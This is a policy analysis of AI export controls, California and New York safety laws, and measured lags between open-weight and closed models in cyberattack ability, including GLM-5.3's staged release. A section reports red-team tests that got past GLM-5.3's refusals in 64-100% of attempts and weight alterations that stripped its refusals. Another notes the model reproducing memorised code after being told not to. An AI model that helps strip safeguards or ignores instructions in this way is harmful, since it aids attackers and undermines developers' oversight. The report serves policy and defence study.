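Companies never had to comply with most of the rule. Its main compliance date was 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

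### Nineteen days in June 2026

A year later the same department imposed a much broader restriction on a single company, Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its two most capable models. The department's stated concern was a possible jailbreak of the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

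This was a new use of export control. The diffusion rule had covered the export of weights, but Anthropic's customers never received any. An analysis in Lawfare calls weights the "cleanest fit" for these powers, since they are the technology itself, and treats whether the law also covers outputs or access to a running model as a separate question.

The Chinese developer Z.ai offered its new model, GLM-5.2, to paying subscribers the next day. It published the weights on 16 June, four days after the order (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). They took up 1.51 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer, but by 17 June nine companies were offering the model online through OpenRouter. The US government later lifted the restriction, and Anthropic's models returned on 1 July.

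In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the episode proves such controls are futile. They point out that Chinese developers narrowed the gap during three years of restrictions on advanced chips, and that Chinese open-weight models now account for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter. They add that a sudden cut-off discourages foreign customers from depending on American AI, and that a ban on foreign nationals shuts out many of the engineers who build the models, since up to 70% of the technical staff at leading US laboratories were born abroad.

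Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument about costs is the stronger half of their case. The gap narrowed under chip controls, but it might have narrowed faster without them, so the trend alone does not show that the controls failed. Popularity on OpenRouter also reflects price and is weak evidence of how much a model helps with cyberattacks. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 as a response to the order. The order may have influenced the timing and marketing, but four days is too short to train a model with 753 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 would have existed anyway, which supports their argument that alternatives were coming but not the suggestion that the order produced this one.

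GLM-5.2 would easily have met three of the four criteria for foreign availability. The fourth, comparable quality, is more doubtful because the relevant quality was the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* compared GLM-5.2's work as an agent with Claude Opus 4.8's, and Opus 4.8 was less capable than the two models Anthropic had withdrawn. The closest substitute may have been American. Axios also reported that OpenAI had just made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive and that the model beat Mythos 5 on important benchmarks. A domestic rival does not count as a foreign source under the export regulations, but it would matter a great deal in an analysis of marginal risk if attackers could get access to it.

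The other reading is that control can be worthwhile even if it only delays the spread of an ability. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks estimated that month that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China. If so, keeping the best closed models from hostile users for part of that time could give software companies a chance to fix flaws first. The diffusion rule had relied on the same reasoning, since the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread. According to a later article in Just Security, export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed once open-weight releases have spread innovation around the world.

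In June the delay was 19 days at most. It was useful if Anthropic spent it closing the jailbreak, and much less useful if attackers simply waited. The order also took the models away from defenders. One security researcher told Axios that he used frontier models to anticipate attacks, and feared that restrictions on American systems would leave defenders with fewer ways to do so. The episode does not settle whether a longer or narrower control would have done more good than harm, but it shows that the old procedure fits AI poorly, because the Secretary has four months to decide on a claim and open models have recently taken about that long to catch up.

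The government could at least try this control and then reverse it, because the models were closed. With an open-weight model, it would have had to issue a similar order before the developer published the weights.

*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would include open-weight models. If China began to require licences for new releases and refused to grant them, American companies would find it harder to argue that an equivalent Chinese model will soon be available anyway.

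### What California counts as already public

*California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on advanced AI, uses availability to determine which risks developers must consider. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Publishing weights counts as a release because the law covers making a model available for others to modify or copy.

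SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law excludes risks from information that the public can get in a "substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model, which includes language models such as Claude and GLM.

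The final words of the exclusion let a developer use a textbook or a website as the baseline, but not a competitor's model that gives the same answer, even if anyone can download it. If ten successive models each repeated the last one's dangerous advice, none of them would qualify for the exclusion on that ground. The wording prevents the gradual drift that post-AI baselines allow. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, legislators added the exclusion late, among changes meant to answer opponents' concerns. The exclusion is a concession to developers, but it is narrower than those several of them had already written into their own safety policies.

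The choice of baseline also affects which evidence is useful. In the mid-2025 laboratory trial, the participants who had the internet but no AI tools worked under conditions close to California's baseline, so their results help show what people can do with public sources. OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss was about as good as Kimi K2 would not help a developer use the exclusion, because Kimi K2 is also a foundation model.

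The baseline isn't completely fixed, however. If a language model writes a clear guide to a dangerous procedure and someone posts it on a website, a later developer could argue that the website is now the source, while a regulator could reply that the guide still comes from a foundation model. The law does not settle this, and as AI-written text fills more of the web, the pre-AI baseline could gradually come to include what AI has added.

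A larger uncertainty is that the text does not define the point at which a collection of public facts becomes assistance. Suppose a novice sends a model photographs of a failed experiment, and the model recognises the contamination, suggests a different material and rewrites the next day's plan. Every fact it uses might be in a public textbook, so a developer could argue that the risk comes only from public information. The better reading is probably that no textbook contains a diagnosis of this person's experiment in a similar form, and that the legislature meant more than facts when it wrote of expert-level assistance. The same problem arises when a model gathers scattered papers into one ordered procedure, the benefit Gopal and colleagues expected novices to get from a model.

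The exclusion is little help to a developer whose model acts on its own. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the intrusion causes the harm, and it hardly matters that the technique was on a public website. As models do more of the work themselves, a test based on available information will cover less of the risk.

### SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

The California Legislature's earlier bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would instead have excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model. Covered models were mainly those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. The LessWrong post *my takes on sb 1047* corrects a common claim that the bill exempted all public information. A developer could still have been responsible for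 harm from public information that an ordinary person could not reasonably have obtained.

The table compares how the exclusions would probably apply to several kinds of output. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so courts have not had to interpret it. The entries for the other laws are interpretations of their text.

| What the model provides | SB 1047 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
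| A method in common textbooks | Excluded | Excluded |
| A method in a public source that only specialists could find | Counts as a risk | Excluded if the form is similar enough |
| An answer otherwise available only from smaller AI models | Excluded if an ordinary person could get it | Counts as a risk |
| An answer otherwise available only from other leading models | Counts as a risk | Counts as a risk |
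| A diagnosis of the user's own failed experiment | Unclear | Unclear, though harder to exclude |

SB 1047 was therefore stricter about obscure sources and more lenient about other AI models. The amount of information it counted as available elsewhere would also have grown over time. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing power, so models below the limit would eventually have given answers that once required a covered model.

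The exclusion also mattered more in the earlier bill, SB 1047, because it could have determined whether a release was legal. That bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no such ban. Its exclusion affects what a developer must assess and disclose, and a company that reports a serious catastrophic risk may still publish the weights.

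New York now uses California's wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, and the compromise replaced much of the text. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the 2025 text and adopted the same exclusion, which again rules out foundation models as sources. Enforcement begins in January 2027. New York is stricter in other respects. For instance, it requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

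Under either law, a developer could still cite a competitor's model when arguing about causation. A risk counts only if the developer's own model would "materially contribute" to the harm. That wording does not obviously require the harm to be impossible without the model, so two equally capable models could both contribute. New York's law also leaves a large developer free to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for an alleged harm. A developer there can't use a rival's open-weight model to qualify for the public-information exclusion, but after a disaster it could argue that the attacker had relied on the rival's model instead.

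## How far open models trail closed ones, and the time this gives defenders

Keeping a dangerous ability inside closed models may only delay its spread. The length of the delay depends on the capability gap, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The gap also determines how fast the baseline for marginal risk moves, because once an open-weight model catches up with today's best closed models, anyone can download a model with the same abilities. The gap gives defenders preparation time before attackers can use a dangerous ability without safeguards.

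### How to count the months

Analysts usually measure how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high on the same tests and counting the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The model scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

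This figure measures how long GLM-5.2's level of ability had already existed. It doesn't show how far GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, which scored 60, or when an open-weight model would reach that score.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Suppose a closed model comes out in January and an open-weight model matches it in May. A second closed model comes out in May, and an open-weight model matches it in September. Each ability took four months to reach open-weight models, so defenders had four months to prepare. But at the end of August, the best open-weight model was only as good as the closed model from January, which put it eight months behind. The average lag between May and September was about six months.

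Defenders can have less time to prepare than the gap between closed and open models if attackers jailbreak the closed model on its first day, or if its developer doesn't let defenders use it. They can have more time if someone correctly predicts an ability before any model has it.

### The British study of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it was released.

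One part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws, breaking encryption and figuring out how a finished program works. AISI rated 18 of them as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) each. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

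The other main test was a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. A model must complete the attack's 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not the leading one even when it was released.

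AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The new range applies to GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the network would give a longer lag. The 2025 figures come from internal tests, so outsiders can't easily check how much of the narrowing is due to one unusually good model.

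A lag in months also doesn't measure differences in price. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28, so the same money bought about 45 times as many solutions with DeepSeek. An open-weight model that only matches last winter's closed models can still add risk by making more attempts affordable. It also makes defensive testing cheaper. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, and real costs may differ from these prices.

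AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes it easier to attack than a well-protected company. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer network tests. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. If planning is the problem, better software around the model might close part of the gap without new weights.

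### American tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, reached a similar figure by a different method. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran the model on its own servers. It found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, which put it four months behind, and similar to GPT-5.2 overall, which put it six months behind.

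CAISI combines results using item response theory, a technique from the design of school examinations. It estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model gets more credit for solving tasks that other models fail. A model with a 400-point lead on the resulting scale has ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time.

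The individual scores, in per cent, show how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
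| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| School mathematics competition | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on the attack-building test. The last two tests show little of this gap because nearly every model gets nearly everything right on them.

CAISI tested the closed models with their external filters off, but the public gets them with the filters on. Either way, users of GLM-5.2 face fewer obstacles than users of the closed models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step.

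AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading US models. It scored 32.2% on the attack-building test, while those models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The leading models could run any code they chose on the target in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 could in none. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading models reached step 28.5.

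Kimi K3 nevertheless completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Averages can obscure this kind of result, and an attacker with many targets doesn't need a reliable tool. If the true success rate were 10%, an attacker who tried 20 similar networks would have an 88% chance of breaking into at least one. Ten runs are too few to establish the rate, which could be below 1% or above 40%. On a real network, each failure might also alert someone.

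In July AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would match the large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had provided a partial answer. Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5, the best closed model of June, on three new simulated networks, though neither could complete AISI's hardest one. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, five months after Mythos 5. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the abilities available to everyone had increased. A steady gap therefore doesn't mean steady risk, because the open-weight baseline keeps rising at about the pace of the frontier a few months earlier.

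Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A measured gap between open and closed models can therefore partly reflect what a developer chose to leave out. Someone might narrow the gap by fine-tuning the model on such data.

### Why the estimates disagree

Even for a single model, GLM-5.2, the lag ranges from about three months to almost seven.

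| Basis of the comparison | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI's combined cyber score | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's combined score for all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they test different skills. Epoch AI's four-month average is for general ability, which it had estimated at three months in October 2025. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index. AISI's finding that the gap had narrowed is compatible with Epoch AI's slightly longer general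 lag, since they cover different abilities and one new release could easily shift either by a month.

The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. Developers can train for a public test deliberately, or by accident because its answers are on the web. GLM-5.2 may be an example. Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it clearly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had kept private.

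A model can also score well on benchmarks before it is useful in practice. The same analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks for which customers pay Anthropic. By that standard, open-weight models have come much closer to closed ones since early 2025, even though the benchmark gap was smaller then.

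The delay also depends on what hardware people have. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. A well-funded group gets an ability as soon as the first large open-weight model has it, while a person with a gaming computer gets it some months later.

The most relevant estimate for planning a defence is how far open models trail closed ones in the specific ability that concerns defenders, measured on tests that developers haven't seen. If there are several credible estimates, the shortest is the safest to plan around, because defenders lose little by finishing early.

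### Adapting during the gap

Some researchers think using this time well is more realistic than trying to stop the spread altogether. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for keeping models that could cause a catastrophe away from terrorists. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, wrote *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* partly in response. She points out that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A government can therefore keep track of the few companies at the frontier, but to keep a particular dangerous ability out of circulation, it has to watch more people each year.

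Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with large enrichment plants, but would eventually have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner calls the period before an AI ability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to strengthen defences. They could help operators of power grids and water systems rework their security, or prepare to recover from a major attack. Toner would lengthen the buffer by keeping the newest abilities private for months or years and by forecasting them earlier. Unlike a permanent ban, this delay is only worthwhile if people use the time to prepare.

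Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* and describe three kinds of intervention. Avoidance makes an attack harder or less attractive to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For attacks on a power grid, better detection and international prosecution would deter some attackers, AI tools could find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them, and backup generators would keep hospitals running if the power failed. These measures all still work if the attacker uses an open-weight model.

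Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle of assessing a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. They warn that institutions may not complete this cycle fast enough. People took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Some harms from AI may also be irreversible.

Toner admits that the strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly, if several threats arrive at once, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Such a technique would leave no buffer, because people would already have the weights.

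### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a version of this approach in April 2026. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave about 50 partner organisations access to look for flaws in their own and other important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. According to a summary by TechBriefly (2026), Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, ten times as many as it had fixed in an earlier version of the browser using another Claude model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

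Defenders had a short head start. In late September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for the company by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reported that models of similar ability had arrived. Organisations that joined in June had less time.

Fixing flaws has also proved harder than finding them. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects to open-source maintainers, but could confirm fixes for only 97, or about 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Anthropic itself says that progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch what AI finds. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that almost nothing has been patched and that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check its claims. He also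 denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

The 6% figure deserves some caution because it covers only the first weeks, when many reports were new, and leaves out companies that repaired their own products, as Mozilla did. Schneier's complaint about missing details is harder to answer, since Anthropic benefits commercially if people think its model is uniquely powerful. The project shows that a closed model can help defenders find a great many flaws before open models catch up, but the published figures don't show how many of those flaws defenders fixed in that time.

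### When finding is faster than fixing

As an invented example, suppose defenders fix 15% of the remaining serious flaws each month and nobody introduces new ones. After *n* months, 0.85ⁿ of the original flaws remain. The last column of the table applies this to a system that began with three flaws, assuming that defenders are equally likely to fix each one and that the fixes are independent.

| Preparation time | Flaws remaining | Chance that the system still has at least one |
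|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 52% | 89% |
| 7 months | 32% | 69% |
| 10 months | 20% | 48% |

If the gap shrinks from ten months to four, attackers find more than two and a half times as many flaws still unfixed. To cut the unfixed share to 20% in four months, defenders would have to fix a third of the remaining flaws every month, more than double their previous rate. They could do better than the table shows by fixing the most dangerous flaws first, or worse because programmers keep writing new code and stronger models find flaws that earlier ones missed.

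The last column falls more slowly than the one before it because an attacker needs only one way in. Withers (2025) adds in *Tipping the Scales* that the most powerful AI is expensive to run, and that a defender has to run it on everything while an attacker can choose one promising target. At $85 a run, testing 1,000 systems once would cost $85,000. Cheap open-weight models reduce that cost, which is one way a release can help defenders, but they reduce the attacker's costs too.

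A fix doesn't protect anyone until it is installed, and publishing it before then can help attackers, who can study the changed code to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users the patch gap. They recommend keeping fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship. They think even the weekly updates that Firefox and Chrome now release may be too slow. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that phone systems and router firmware have patch gaps too.

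### Harms that nobody can patch

Browsers are among the easiest software to defend because one company can write a fix and send it to millions of computers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a dispute over how well this example applies to other defenders. Clem Delangue, who heads the model-hosting company Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, and the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic, says this is overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, since Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model immediately and most hospitals don't.

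Other defences take even longer to build, and some, such as those against altered intimate images, hardly exist. Toner suggests defending against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Some of these measures need laws, factories or years of research, so a gap of ten months instead of four would make little difference to whether they were ready.

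The gap of four to seven months may not hold in biology, because AISI tested only cybersecurity and says its results can't support conclusions about other abilities. But defenders can prepare before a model demonstrates the danger. In 2025 Toner judged that companies could already foresee models that would help novices make known pathogens, so the time to prepare had begun before anyone could measure a gap.

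## GLM-5.3 before and after its weights were released

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in two steps, which allows a comparison of closed and open access to the same model. On 14 August 2026 the company offered it as a hosted service, running the model on its own computers, and about two weeks later it published the weights. The model's abilities stayed roughly the same, but Z.ai lost most of its control over how people used it.

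Z.ai wanted the two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of open weights.

In *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, Z.ai wrote that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company expanded post-training, the later stage of development that turns a basic language model into one that can carry out tasks. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all its gains over GLM-5.2 come from this stage. This complicates the choice of baseline for judging marginal risk, because GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June and somebody else could in principle have trained them further in the same way. Few attackers could have managed it, though.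 *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai needed more practice environments than its developers could build and had AI agents build some of them.

### What Z.ai controlled for two weeks

Accounts differ on who could use the hosted model. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a limited release to trusted partners, while the DeepLearning.AI article lists subscriptions from $18 a month and a paid API. Either way, Z.ai ran every copy. The table lists the protections Z.ai described at launch and what became of them.

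| Protection | While Z.ai ran every copy | After it published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of users | Selected partners came first, and Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users | Anyone can download the model, though Z.ai still chooses who uses its own service |
| Screening of requests | Z.ai could block a risky request before the model answered | Users can run the model without the filter |
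| Monitoring | Z.ai could watch the model's work and close accounts | Z.ai can't see what private copies do |
| Trained refusals | Users could try to talk the model round but could not alter it | Users can remove the refusals |
| Later improvements | A stronger safeguard reached every user | It reaches only those who choose to install it |

Z.ai acknowledges in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* that it can't control how people use or modify the model once its weights are public.

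*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that many experts favour staged release, with access widening as evidence of safety accumulates. Z.ai's staged release was closer to a timetable, because the company announced an approximate date for the weights before it had finished its assessments. Neither Reuters nor Axios reported any result that would have made it keep the weights private. The main public assessments by outsiders, published by CAISI on 17 September and Anthropic on 29 September, came too late to affect the decision.

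Two weeks is also very little time to fix flaws. Z.ai reported 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). If defenders fixed 15% of such flaws a month, as in the hypothetical example of preparation time, they would have fixed about 8% before the weights were released.

### How good GLM-5.3 is at hacking

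Z.ai published results on two main benchmarks. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in source code and confirm them by making the program fail. ExploitBench tests whether it can turn flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Anthropic also ran ExploitBench, along with an internal test based on open-source software, and *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) gives the detailed figures. The security firm Irregular tested longer, multi-step attacks, as reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026).

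| Tester and task | GLM-5.3 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, CyberGym score | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai, ExploitBench score | 54.4% | GLM-5.2: 24.4%; Kimi K3: 32.2%; Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Z.ai, attack-building tasks completed in two hours | 105 | Mythos 5: 181 |
| Z.ai, the same tasks in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Anthropic, complete attacks on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
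| Anthropic, full control over which code a program runs | 4% of attempts | Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6: none |
| Irregular, scenarios completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a test that was not identical |

GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at building attacks as Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. It had six fewer successes, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. That is too small to rank the two models, because the margin of error is about 4.6 points either way even if every attempt was independent. But GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5, which Anthropic had introduced in June, and it fell further behind when both models had more time.

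GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in one ExploitBench test and succeeded in 12% of attempts in another, probably because the two results measure different things. Charts for Kimi K3 from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, show that the benchmark tracks several milestones on the way to a complete attack. Anthropic counted only complete attacks, which would explain the lower figure.

Anthropic also gave the model to an expert for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in the JavaScript engine of a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

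Anthropic sells access to Claude and benefits if customers and governments think that downloadable models are dangerous, which is a reason to look for other evidence. Two institutes that don't sell competing models have assessed GLM-5.3. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading US systems, while Barry put the lag at six to seven months. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

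These tests still differ from real attacks. In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, so its scores on tasks with public answers may overstate its ability. Finding software errors is also much easier than finding flaws that matter for security. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the technology company noze, notes that CyberGym's researchers obtained 759 crashes in one exercise, but manual checks confirmed only nine previously unknown vulnerabilities among them.

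### How often the safeguards failed

In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the technique. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The tests ran no code, so they measured whether the model would help but not whether its help would have worked.

The range from 64% to 100% is more informative about the effect of publishing the weights than either figure alone. The 64% figure comes from a technique that doesn't require the weights, so a customer of a hosted service could have tried it, although Z.ai's filters might have caught some attempts. The 100% figure comes from a version of the model that Anthropic altered, which required the weights. This version refused between 2% and 12% of the requests in three standard collections of harmful prompts, while the original refused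 more than 90%. It kept nearly all of the original's abilities. Altering the model cost about $4,400 in computing on Anthropic's first attempt, but most users wouldn't have to pay that, because several developers published altered versions within days of the release.

The contrast with Claude reflects both how much effort each company put into its safeguards and who controls them. Z.ai could have trained stronger refusals, but a user could still have removed them. A fairer test of how careful Z.ai was would compare Claude with the hosted GLM-5.3 of late August, with its filters running.

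Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given. Z.ai's plan to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users therefore seems to have had little effect on downloaded copies.

### Exposure to the provider

A safeguard can also deter misuse without refusing requests. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written shortly after GLM-5.2 came out in June, Joshua Saxe argues that closed models deterred attackers because providers logged their conversations. An attacker could use fake accounts and trick the model into helping, but a provider that later discovered the abuse could learn the attacker's methods, goals and targets from the logs and pass them on to defenders. An attacker with a private copy of GLM-5.2 doesn't face this risk. Saxe expected criminals to start selling one another access to such copies, much as they already trade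 in malware and stolen passwords.

If Saxe is right, counting refusals understates what a developer gives up when it publishes weights. The loss also depends on how well the host would have monitored the model's use. In an invented example, 100 people want a model's help with an attack, and 70 of them could use an unmonitored copy if the weights were public.

| | Strict host | Lax host |
|---|---|---|
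| Stay away because they fear exposure | 50 | 20 |
| Try, but the host stops them | 40 | 20 |
| Get help from the hosted model | 10 | 60 |
| Get help once the weights are public | 70 | 70 |
| Added by publishing the weights | 60 | 10 |

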